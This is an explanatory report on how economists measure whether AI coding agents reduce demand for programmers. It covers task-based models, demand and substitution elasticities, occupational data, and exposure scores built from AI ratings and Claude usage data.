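# Measuring whether AI agents replace skilled programmers

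## What would it mean for an AI agent to replace a programmer?

An AI coding agent carries out a multi-step programming task by itself, running tools, editing files and testing the result. Such agents now write much of the code at some companies, and economists disagree about how this affects programmers. AI could substitute for programmers, lowering demand for their labor below what it would have been without AI. It could also augment them, making them more productive in a way that keeps or raises demand for their labor. Researchers look for signs of each in job advertisements, payroll records, wages, working hours and the volume of finished software, mostly with US data. Programmers get so much attention because they took up generative AI early and heavily. *AI and Coder Employment*, by the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026), cites early usage data from the AI company Anthropic,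 in which computer and mathematical occupations, 3.4 percent of the workforce, accounted for more than a third of queries to the Claude chatbot.

People who say that AI replaces programmers may mean any of three things. The first is task replacement, where an agent does a task that a person used to do, such as writing tests. The second is labor saving, where a firm needs fewer programmers to make the same software. The third is substitution in the economists' sense, where employers in total want fewer programmers than they would have without AI. Commentators often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

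Task replacement, labor saving and lower demand for programmers are separate effects. Suppose 100 programmers each write one program a year and spend a fifth of their time on testing. If an agent takes over the testing, each program takes 0.8 of a programmer's year, so the agent has replaced a task and also saved labor, because 80 people could write the same 100 programs. Programs also become cheaper to make, so their price may fall and customers may order more. If they order 150, the work needs 150 × 0.8 = 120 programmers, a fifth more than before. If they order 110, it needs only 88. Demand for programmers is unchanged at 125 programs. The agent is equally capable in each case, so a demonstration of its abilities cannot show how many programmers employers will want. The example also assumes that nobody checks the agent's tests. If checking took up all the time the agent had freed, the agent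 would have replaced the task without saving any labor.

Something like the 120-programmer case seems to have happened in the United States so far. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) divides the inflation-adjusted output of US software by the number of software developers. That ratio grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 through 2025. Software output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so employers needed more developers even though each one produced more. The number of developers has risen by over 400,000 since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, reaching 2.5 million in February 2026. Bessen calls the recent productivity figures only suggestive, since they cover three years, and the calculation does not isolate AI from other changes in how firms make software. Bessen also thinks the pattern could end, as it did in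 textiles, where cheaper cloth raised employment for over a century until people had about as much cloth as they wanted. Developer employment might also have risen more without AI, so its growth does not rule out substitution.

### Assistants and agents

How much labor AI saves depends on the kind of tool. A coding assistant completes lines of code or answers questions while a person does the programming, so the person finishes the same task faster. GitHub Copilot, which predates ChatGPT, began as an assistant, and programmers used the early ChatGPT in the same way. Crane and Soto treat assistants as complements to coders because an assistant raises what each coder can finish in a day, though they add that employment could still fall if customers do not want much more code. Agents make task replacement far more common because the programmer hands over the whole task and judges the result.

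The two kinds of tool spread at different times, which affects how to interpret any study of jobs. Most evidence on the use of agents comes from single AI companies describing their own customers. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models from many developers. It counts tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that AI companies use to measure usage. A token counts as agentic if the response containing it ends with the model calling an outside tool, for instance to run code or change a file.

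| Month | All tokens on OpenRouter (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.23 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.86 | 1.51 | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.42 | 1.82 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.01 | 5.60 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.89 | 38.90 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188.34 | 120.16 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.26 | 371.10 | 76.8% |

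From June to September 2025 the share stayed between 8.2 and 8.7 percent. On September 29 Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a new version of its coding agent, and the share then rose every month through September 2026. The jump in May 2025 lasted only one month, so a single month's reading may be unreliable, but the rise after September 2025 is too long and too steep to be noise. A study whose data end before October 2025 therefore mostly describes assistants and chatbots, even if it was published later.

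The series is a better guide to timing than to scale. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's token use, while OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, puts the share at roughly 1 percent, according to the business-software site SaaStr. OpenRouter's users are also not typical. Its *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that creative roleplay and coding were unusually popular. Not all agentic use is programming. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, coding accounted for 33.2 percent of tokens and other agent work, such as running office workflows, for 33.3 percent. Counting tokens also overstates how many requests involve agents, because the average coding request in that sample used 61,007 tokens, more than six times the average for requests outside coding and agent work.

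### Who counts as a programmer

US statistics have no single category for people who write software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* profile (occupation code 15-1251) covers people who write, modify and test code and who turn developers' designs into instructions a computer can follow. Software developers (15-1252) work out what users need and design the software. Writing code "is not their primary responsibility", according to the bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* profile. The bureau says the duties overlap in some businesses, and job titles in the industry do not follow the distinction closely.

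The two codes differ greatly in size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), based on a survey of employers, reports 92,230 computer programmers and 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025. The bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, based on a household survey that asks people about their own jobs, reports 389,000 computer programmers in the labor force, about four times the employers' count, and 2,330,000 software developers. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, but they made up only 6 percent of programmers in 2024, so most of the gap in programmer counts probably comes from workers and employers describing the same jobs differently.

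The choice of occupational code can change the conclusion. A Washington Post analysis of household data, as reported by VICE, found that programming jobs fell 27.5 percent over two years while software developer jobs fell 0.3 percent. Citing the same analysis, Fortune (2025) reported that programmer employment was at its lowest since 1980. Much of the long-term decline came before generative AI. In the *Employed full time* series from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, the number of full-time computer programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 425,000 in 2019. It was 422,000 in 2022, 325,000 in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025, which is too uneven to draw strong conclusions from yearly changes.

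Employer counts show the same pattern. The blog post *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* (2026) compares the surveys of May 2024 and May 2025 and finds that employment fell 16 percent for computer programmers and rose 2 percent for software developers. The comparison is weakened by overlap, because each estimate pools six half-yearly rounds of responses and the two share four of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that this pooling limits the survey's usefulness for tracking change. Some of the fall may also be relabeling. The bureau expects higher-skilled programming tasks to shift from programmers to developers, which would lower the programmer count even if the same people kept doing the work. The counts can also miss new software work. The blog post gives the example of a marketing manager who builds a dashboard with AI but is still counted as a marketing manager.

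Crane and Soto group occupations by skill rather than job title. They use O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor that rates the importance of computer programming in most occupations from 1 to 5, and count every occupation rated above 2.76 as a "coder" occupation. The group includes computer programmers (rated 4.75), web developers and database administrators, as well as less obvious members such as physicists and the people who program and run computer-controlled machine tools. It covers about 3.7 percent of US employment, or 5.7 million jobs.

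Crane and Soto chose to include software developers, the largest occupation in the group. O*NET has no programming rating for them, and an estimate based on its list of their tasks came out low because the list focuses on designing software and meeting clients. Crane and Soto overrode that estimate after reading survey respondents' descriptions of their duties, which suggested hands-on coding. When they made the group about a quarter smaller or larger, nearly all their estimates still showed coder employment slowing after ChatGPT, but about half lost statistical significance. Leaving out software developers made little difference.

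### What researchers can measure, and what they cannot

Once a study has settled whom to count, it can track several outcomes. Output, the amount of software produced, bears on labor saving when combined with headcount. Job postings, hires, separations (people who quit or lose their jobs), headcount, pay and hours worked bear on demand for programmers. These outcomes change at different speeds. For example, if a firm with 100 programmers loses 10 a year and cuts its hiring from 10 to 5, hires fall by half but headcount falls by only 5 percent that year. The firm may also cut hiring before AI has saved any labor. Crane and Soto note that when hiring and firing are costly, a firm that expects AI to do the work soon may stop hiring and wait.

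All of these outcomes are hard to measure because substitution means lower demand than there would have been without AI, and nobody can observe the labor market without AI. Researchers have to estimate it, and they call the estimate a counterfactual. Bessen counts more developers than ever, while Crane and Soto estimate that coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it otherwise would have. These findings can both be true because they cover different groups of workers, and because Bessen compares today with 2022 while Crane and Soto compare today with a counterfactual.

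Crane and Soto estimate how many coders there would be if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. Suppose 60 of 100 coders work in an industry that grows 5 percent and 40 in one that shrinks 5 percent. The estimate would be 63 + 38 = 101 coders. If the actual count were 98, Crane and Soto would attribute the gap of 3 to something that affected coders in particular. They ran the same test on workers in the jobs least exposed to AI and found no consistent break after ChatGPT. However, the method takes each industry's growth as given. If AI makes software cheaper and software firms expand, the estimate rises too, and the gap then measures whether firms employ fewer coders relative to their other staff. That is closer to labor saving than to a fall in total demand for coders. Crane and Soto say they do not account for AI's effects on prices or on overall demand for labor.

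Difference-in-differences is another common way to build a counterfactual. It compares the change in a group that something has affected with the change in a group that it has not affected, or not yet. Suppose firms that adopt AI agents hired 100 programmers last year and 80 this year, while firms that did not adopt them hired 100 and then 90. Hiring fell by 20 at the adopters and by 10 at the others, so the estimated effect of adoption is −20 − (−10) = −10 hires. The method uses the non-adopters to infer that the adopters would have hired 90 programmers this year without AI agents.

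The inference holds only if hiring in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Firms choose whether to adopt, and adopters may differ from other firms from the start. If the adopters had hired too many people during the pandemic and would have cut back to 80 anyway, the true effect is zero. If they were growing quickly and would have hired 105, the true effect is −25. The method also assumes that adoption doesn't affect hiring at the other firms. Suppose both groups would have hired 100 without AI, but the adopters won customers from their rivals, who therefore cut hiring from 100 to 90. AI has then reduced hiring by 30 in total, yet the four numbers are the same and the estimate is still −10 for the adopters. Even a sound comparison between firms can therefore miss much of the change in total demand.

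Borri and colleagues made the same assumption when they studied the release of Claude Code 2.0. They had no group of unaffected firms, so they compared companies whose share prices had moved more closely with the growth of agent use with those whose prices had moved less closely. They assumed that without the release, job postings at both groups would have grown at similar rates, after allowing for industry and company characteristics. Before the release they found no significant relation between this exposure and the growth of postings. Afterwards, postings grew more slowly at the more exposed companies. The lack of a significant relation before the release makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it, because some other change in the autumn of 2025 could have affected the same companies at the same time.

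## When does automating coding tasks reduce the demand for programmers?

Employers need fewer programmers when agents take over more programming work than the demand for cheaper software adds. Economists study that balance with task-based models, which treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) built such a model in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* to explain how computers had changed work in the United States. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, as in much bookkeeping, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to program them, as in driving through city traffic or making a persuasive argument.

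The model assumes that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones. It also assumes that the two are imperfect substitutes, so a firm cannot fully make up for missing nonroutine work by doing more routine work. Finally, the more routine work a firm gets done, the more an extra hour of nonroutine work is worth. Total output, Q, is

Q = (R + C)^(1−b) × N^b

where R is routine labor, C is computer power that does the same work, N is nonroutine labor, and b is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose b is 0.5 and cheap computers raise R + C by 44 percent. An extra hour of nonroutine work then adds 20 percent more output than before, because the square root of 1.44 is 1.2. Cheaper computers push people out of routine tasks and raise the demand for people in the rest.

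US data from 1960 to 1998 fit this account. Starting in the 1970s, labor moved away from routine tasks, mostly in industries that were computerizing quickly. Almost half of the resulting shift in demand toward college graduates came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same, so counting job titles would miss them.

In 2003 computers could not do flexible problem-solving, which makes up much of programming. Agents now write code without anyone spelling out the rules, so whether a task is routine no longer determines whether a machine can do it. The assumption of imperfect substitutes still matters. If an agent can write code but cannot find out what a customer needs, people who can find that out become more valuable as code gets cheaper.

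### Displacement, lower costs and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add a force that the earlier model leaves out, the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. In their account, automation displaces people from the tasks that machines take over, but it also lowers costs, which raises output and so the demand for people in the remaining tasks. New tasks also raise the demand for labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labor demand by the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labor. It equals value added (sales minus the cost of materials and services bought from other firms) multiplied by labor's share of value added.

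Suppose a software firm has value added of $10 million and ten equally important tasks, six done by programmers and four by machines. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share equals the share of tasks that people do, so programmers earn $6 million. If an agent takes over one of their tasks, their share falls to 50 percent, and value added would have to rise by 20 percent, to $12 million, to keep the wage bill at $6 million. If lower costs raise value added by only 10 percent, to $11 million, the wage bill falls to $5.5 million. If the firm then also replaces an old machine task with a new one that only people can do, labor's share returns to 60 percent and the wage bill rises to $6.6 million.

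Automation hurts workers most when it saves little money. If a programmer's time on a task costs $100 and an agent does it for $95, programmers lose $100 of work and the firm saves only $5. If the agent costs $20, programmers lose the same work but the firm saves $80, which it can use to cut prices or expand. Acemoglu and Restrepo say savings are most likely to be small when wages are already low and the machine is only slightly better than the workers. Programmers are well paid, so agents could save a lot, though time spent checking the agents' work reduces the saving.

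Programming is itself a product of new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo list software development, database design and computer security among the work that computers created while replacing clerks. They also report that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. New work tends to pay more as well, because few people have the skills for it at first, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*

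New tasks do not appear at a steady rate, however. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement was stronger, and the creation of new tasks considerably weaker, in the three decades before their study than in the decades before that. New coding tasks may also go to people who are not programmers. Crane and Soto expect that workers in other occupations may start coding with AI's help, which would increase the amount of programming done without adding programming jobs.

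### How much more software customers buy

The strength of the cost effect depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In the simplest case, programmers are the only input and AI makes each of them A times as productive. A program then takes 1/A as much labor and costs 1/A as much to make. Competition between software firms pushes the price down in step, and customers buy A^e times as many programs. The labor needed to make them is A^e × 1/A, so employment changes by a factor of

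A^(e−1)

If programmers become 50 percent more productive, A is 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment is multiplied by 1.5^(−0.5) = 0.82, a fall of about 18 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is multiplied by 1.5^0.5 = 1.22, a rise of about 22 percent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the extra sales use up all the labor that AI saves, and employment does not change. A larger productivity gain makes the changes larger, but employment still falls when the elasticity is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. If A is 3, employment falls 42 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises 73 percent at 1.5.

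The earlier example of agents that take over testing fits the same formula. Each program took 0.8 of a programmer's year, so A was 1.25. If customers order 150 programs instead of 100, the elasticity is about 1.8, and if they order 110, it is about 0.4.

The formula depends on firms cutting their prices. If they don't, customers buy no more than before and employment falls to 1/A of its previous level, a drop of a third when A is 1.5. If firms pass on about half the gain, the price falls 18 percent instead of 33 percent, and employment falls by about 10 percent even with an elasticity of 1.5. Many companies also write software for their own use and never price it. For them, a high elasticity means that lower costs make many shelved projects worth doing.

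The elasticity can also change as software gets cheaper. Suppose customers buy 300 − 200P programs, where P is the price and starts at 1. At first they buy 100 programs and the elasticity is 2. As programmers become more productive and the price falls, employment rises to a peak 12.5 percent above its starting level at A = 1.33. It returns to its starting level at A = 2 and is 37.5 percent below it at A = 4, because customers by then have most of the software they want. Bessen describes this path for textiles. Early job growth therefore does not show that growth will continue.

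Economists cannot say in advance whether the elasticity of demand for coding is above or below 1. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. If they are right, the same technology could reduce employment at first and raise it later. Bessen found that software output has grown faster than output per developer. An elasticity above 1 would produce this pattern, but demand for software may also have grown for reasons other than its price.

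### Programmers and agents as two inputs

The formula above treats AI as a free improvement in programmers' speed. In practice, firms pay for agents and choose how much work to give them, so programmers and agents are two inputs with separate prices. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily firms swap one for the other. If s is 2 and agents become 1 percent cheaper relative to programmers, firms raise the ratio of agent use to programmers by 2 percent.

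Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, gives the rule for labor and capital, and it applies equally to programmers and agents. With k as the agents' share of the total cost of making software,

percentage change in programmers = k × (s − e) × percentage change in agents' price

When agents get cheaper, the demand for programmers falls only if s is greater than e, meaning that firms replace programmers with agents more readily than customers buy more software as its price falls.

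Suppose agents account for 20 percent of costs, their price falls by 10 percent, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. The cost of making software falls by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percent, so customers buy 1.5 × 2 = 3 percent more of it. That alone would raise the demand for programmers by 3 percent. But firms also replace some of the programmers they use for each program with agents, which lowers demand by 0.2 × s × 10 = 2s percent, where s is the elasticity of substitution between agents and programmers. Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, calls these the scale effect and the substitution effect.

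*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that s is 0.25 for AI and human effort. At that value, the substitution effect is 0.5 percent and demand for programmers rises by 2.5 percent. If s is 2.5, a value chosen for illustration, the substitution effect is 5 percent and demand falls by 2 percent. Both cases assume the same cost of agents and the same customer demand.

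The rule requires that doubling both inputs doubles output and that firms compete until price equals cost. Firms must also be able to hire any number of programmers, and buy any amount of agent use, without changing the wage or the price. This last condition probably fails for several years at a time, because training programmers takes time. Any change in demand would then partly affect pay, so headcount would change by less than the rule implies. Hamermesh also leaves out hiring and firing costs, and so describes the eventual level of employment but not how quickly firms reach it.

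The comparison of s with e also applies only to one occupation or industry. For a whole economy at full employment, Hamermesh treats output as fixed, so the elasticity of demand no longer matters. Cheaper agents then reduce the labor needed at a given wage whenever s is above zero. Elastic demand for software can therefore protect programmers' jobs, but it does not determine the effect on workers as a whole.

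#### Large price changes

The rule is exact only for small price changes, and the price of agents can change a great deal. The relevant price is per unit of work, so an agent that completes twice as many tasks for the same fee has halved in price. If that price falls by 90 percent and both elasticities stay constant, the number of programmers is multiplied by c^(s−e), where c is the new cost of making a program divided by the old cost.

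| | s = 0.25 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in programmers by the rule for small changes | +22.5% | −18% |
| Exact change in programmers | +35% | −73% |
| Agents' share of costs after the price cut (20% before) | 4% | 89% |

*Effect of a 90 percent fall in agents' price when the elasticity of demand is 1.5.*

The direction is the same either way, but the rule badly understates the size of the change when agents substitute easily for programmers. As agents get cheaper, firms spend a growing share of their budget on them, so each further price cut has a larger effect than the one before. The direction could also change if demand became less elastic as customers got most of the software they wanted.

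#### Agents that take over whole tasks

The elasticity of substitution, s, may also change. A firm that uses a coding assistant can vary the mix of human and machine work on a task, but an agent may do all of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compares a model in which machines gradually replace labor within tasks with one in which they take over small tasks entirely. The second model gives results close to those of the first with a higher elasticity of substitution. An estimate of s made before agents took over a task may therefore be too low afterward. If s rose from below e to above it, further price cuts would start to reduce the demand for programmers instead of raising it.

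### Which tasks the agents take over

Neither formula depends on whether agents take over the easy or the hard parts of a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that this can determine who benefits. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over, so the hardest remaining task limits who can enter. If machines take over the tasks that need little expertise, people spend their time on the expert ones. They produce and earn more, but fewer people qualify. If machines take over the expert tasks, less skilled people can do the rest, so employment rises and pay falls.

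Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed training and kept counting and stocking.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks (including bookkeepers) | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
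| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

*Pay is adjusted for inflation.*

The pattern holds across 303 US occupations. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by looking for words that are rare in everyday English and belong to a particular field. They compared official descriptions of each occupation from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Wages rose and employment fell relative to the average in occupations that lost inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened in occupations that lost expert tasks. Separately from this effect, occupations that gained tasks on balance grew, and those that lost tasks shrank.

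Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, use the same distinction to explain the changes AI is now bringing. If agents write tests and make simple fixes while people design systems and review code, programmers could follow the path of accounting clerks. There would be fewer programmers, they would earn more, and beginners who cannot yet judge an agent's code would find it harder to enter the field. If agents do the difficult coding and people mainly describe what they want, programmers could follow the path of inventory clerks, with more people able to do the job for lower pay.

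Employment in the two official occupations might even move in different directions. Writing code is the expert part of a computer programmer's job, but for many software developers it supports the harder work of design. The model implies that the number of programmers should grow as agents take over their expert tasks, but it has been falling. The loss of tasks, which lowers employment in Autor and Thompson's data, may explain more of that fall than any change in expertise.

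The evidence also comes from a period before generative AI, and the model assumes an elasticity of demand above 1. Autor and Thompson accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because customers needed only so much accounting. In the model, employment rises when an occupation loses expert tasks, but the gain is temporary because employment slowly shrinks as automation continues. In lecture slides from MIT (2026), wages stay level or fall when an occupation loses expert tasks, and employment stays level or falls when it loses inexpert ones.

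### Spread across a job or concentrated in a few tasks

Hampole and colleagues also ask whether AI affects most of a job a little or a small part of it a lot. Suppose a job has five equally important tasks. One AI tool cuts the cost of machine work by 20 percent in every task, while another cuts it by 100 percent in one task and does nothing for the rest. The average cut is 20 percent in both cases, but only the second tool leaves unaffected tasks that the worker can move to. Hampole and colleagues measure this difference by concentration, the average squared gap between each task's improvement and the mean improvement. It is 0 for the first tool and (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) ÷ 5 = 0.16 for the second.

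For a given average improvement in machines across an occupation's tasks, their model implies more demand for the occupation when the improvement is concentrated in fewer tasks. Workers shift their time to tasks that machines do less well, and that time becomes more valuable because the tasks complement each other. By the same logic as Hamermesh's rule, a larger average improvement lowers demand if machines substitute for labor within tasks more easily than the firm can expand its use of what the occupation produces.

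To test the model, Hampole and colleagues used online resumes and job postings for publicly traded US companies from 2014 to 2023. They identified the employees who built AI systems at each firm, used a language model to extract what the systems did, and compared the results with about 20,000 standard task descriptions. A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while the same rise in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) Firms that used more AI also grew faster and hired more people, which offset much of the remaining loss.

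Firms choose which jobs to automate, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Hampole and colleagues dealt with this partly by predicting each firm's AI use from the universities where it recruited in 2005–2009. If those universities later produced many AI specialists, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to its current plans. This method identifies only which jobs gained or lost relative to others, so it cannot show whether AI changed total employment.

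Hampole and colleagues left computer and mathematical occupations out of the job estimates because about half of the people who build AI systems work in them, so these numbers don't cover programmers. The data also end in 2023 and mostly describe machine-learning systems from before generative AI. The mechanism still applies to programmers, and it gives a reason to expect agents to affect them differently from earlier tools. An agent that only writes tests concentrates its effect on one task, and programmers can spend the saved time on design. An agent that plans, codes, tests and writes documentation raises the average exposure of their tasks and leaves fewer tasks to move to.

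### What substitution and augmentation predict

Researchers rarely observe the elasticities directly, so they look for their effects in output, hiring, pay and hours. Some of these outcomes, most clearly software output, move the same way whether AI substitutes for programmers or augments them. Cheaper production raises output under augmentation, and also under substitution unless customers would not buy more software however low the price.

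Hiring figures can mislead if they cover only one level of experience. Suppose a firm would have hired 10 junior and 10 senior programmers without AI, and agents do much of the work it usually gives to juniors. If it hires 4 juniors and 12 seniors, total hiring falls from 20 to 16. If it hires 8 juniors and 14 seniors, the total rises to 22. Junior hiring falls and senior hiring rises in both cases, so neither figure alone shows whether agents are substituting for programmers overall or augmenting them. If agents took over senior work first, senior hiring would fall and junior hiring would rise instead.

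Average pay can rise because firms hire fewer beginners. If 60 juniors earn $80,000 and 40 seniors earn $150,000, their average pay is $108,000. If half the juniors leave, the average rises to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise. Comparing people with the same experience avoids this problem, but Autor and Thompson's work shows why we still need to look at pay and employment together. A fall in demand pushes both down. If pay rises while employment falls, the likelier cause is that fewer people qualify for the remaining work.

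The models in this section do not distinguish between employing more people and having the same people work longer. Programmers who finish tasks faster might go home earlier, or their employers might give them more to do, and either could happen whether AI substitutes for programmers or augments them. Programmers' total hours are more informative because they combine headcount with hours per person.

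The table gives the expected sign of each change compared with a world without AI, assuming that agents mainly take over junior work. A zero means no change.

| Outcome | If AI substitutes | If AI augments | Can it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 0 or + | + | No, if output rises |
| Junior hiring | − | + or − | Only if it rises |
| Senior hiring | + or − | 0 or + | Only if it falls |
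| Average pay of all programmers | + or − | + or − | No |
| Pay of programmers with the same experience | − | 0 or + | Only together with total hours |
| Hours per programmer | + or − | + or − | No |
| Total hours of all programmers | − | 0 or + | Only together with pay for the same experience |

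## How is a job's exposure to AI measured?

Researchers looking for these effects must first decide which workers AI could have affected. Payroll records and job advertisements rarely show who uses AI, so most studies rank occupations by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or how much of it people already do with AI. They then compare hiring or employment in highly exposed occupations with hiring or employment in less exposed ones. A poor score makes the comparison less reliable. For example, if it puts affected jobs in the less exposed group, the difference between the groups understates the effect of AI.

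### Rating what AI could do

One widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). Raters considered the 19,265 tasks that O*NET lists across occupations. For each task, they judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with tasks that O*NET marks as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

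Suppose a job has two core tasks, rated 1 and 0.5, and one supplemental task, rated 0. Core tasks count double, so the job's score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.6. The half point for tasks that need extra software is a judgment. Counting those tasks as 0 would lower the score to 0.4, and counting them as 1 would raise it to 0.8. When people do the rating, the average occupation scores 0.14 if those tasks count as 0, 0.30 if they count as 0.5, and 0.46 if they count as 1. Coding agents are extra software of this kind, so for programmers a full point is probably closer to the truth now than it was in 2023.

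People and OpenAI's GPT-4 model rated the tasks, and they gave the same rating about 66 percent of the time. GPT-4 matched its own ratings only 76 percent of the time when given a different version of the instructions. Averaging over an occupation's tasks evens out many of these disagreements. The human raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the jobs they were judging.

The score measures whether AI saves time on a task, but not whether a person still does the task. Writing a test scores 1 if a coding assistant halves the time a programmer needs, and also if an agent writes the test alone. Eloundou and colleagues therefore treat exposure as a sign of possible economic impact, without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. A job's average score also doesn't show whether AI speeds up every task or only a few, a difference that mattered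 for employment in Hampole and colleagues' data.

### Counting what people use AI for

A score can instead be based on what people ask AI to do. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic has published since early 2025, matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. Its first release, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used a million conversations from free and individual paid accounts in December 2024 and January 2025. Claude assigned each one to the O*NET task that fit best. To protect privacy, the researchers kept only tasks that came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. About 36 percent of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4 percent did in at least three-quarters.

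Claude also sorts conversations by how the person works with it, and Anthropic groups the results into automation and augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", or only sends the result back for changes. It counts as augmentation if the user develops the work together with Claude, asks for an explanation or wants feedback. The augmentation label describes a conversation and doesn't imply that demand for programmers will hold steady or rise. Anthropic (2026) tracked both categories through 2025.

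| Share of Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Automation with almost no back-and-forth | 27% | 39% | 32% |

*The last row is part of the automation share. Some conversations have neither label.*

Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have drawn users back toward collaboration in the autumn. If so, product changes can move the automation share by several points in three months, even when no one's job has changed.

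Companies automate more than individuals do. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that automation made up 77 percent of business use through its API, which lets other software send requests to Claude, compared with about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), by February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly on Claude.ai and automation had fallen sharply in the API. The latest release, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), gives no new overall figure for automation in its text.

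The Anthropic Economic Index puts computer and mathematical occupations at roughly 30 percent of Claude usage. Code and technical work makes up about a sixth of what people get from Claude's chatbot and from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work. That figure excludes Claude Code. The first release put computer and mathematical tasks at 37 percent, but people have been moving coding work from the chatbot to Claude Code, and personal use of the chatbot has grown, so the fall does not show that people code less with Claude.

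### Observed exposure

In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combined the ratings and the usage data in a score they call observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one AI could speed up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmented use half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Suppose programmers spend half their time on a task that people fully automate with Claude, 30 percent on one where Claude only assists, and 20 percent on one that never appears in the data. Their score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

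Computer programmers rank first, at 75 percent. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score 33 percent, compared with 94 percent when the average uses only the ratings of what AI could do. A score of 94 percent can barely rise as agents improve, so usage data are the better guide to how AI coding has changed since 2023. The weights are debatable, however, because giving automated use twice the weight of augmented use assumes that handing a task to AI endangers jobs more than working on it with AI. A study that uses the score cannot test that assumption.

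Massenkoff and McCrory used the US household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had zero exposure. After ChatGPT's release, unemployment rose slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The smallest difference the comparison could detect is about 1 percentage point, so it could miss a large rise in unemployment among programmers. Crane and Soto's coders are 3.7 percent of employment, so even if all of them belong to the most exposed quarter, they make up only about 15 percent of that quarter. If their unemployment rate rose by 5 points and nobody else's changed, the rate for the whole quarter would rise by about 0.7 points.

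Hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 gives a stronger hint. The share starting a new job each month stayed at about 2 percent in unexposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed ones, and the two rates visibly separated in 2024. The estimated drop averages 14 percent from the 2022 level over the period since ChatGPT, and is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such drop. The young people whom employers did not hire may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately.

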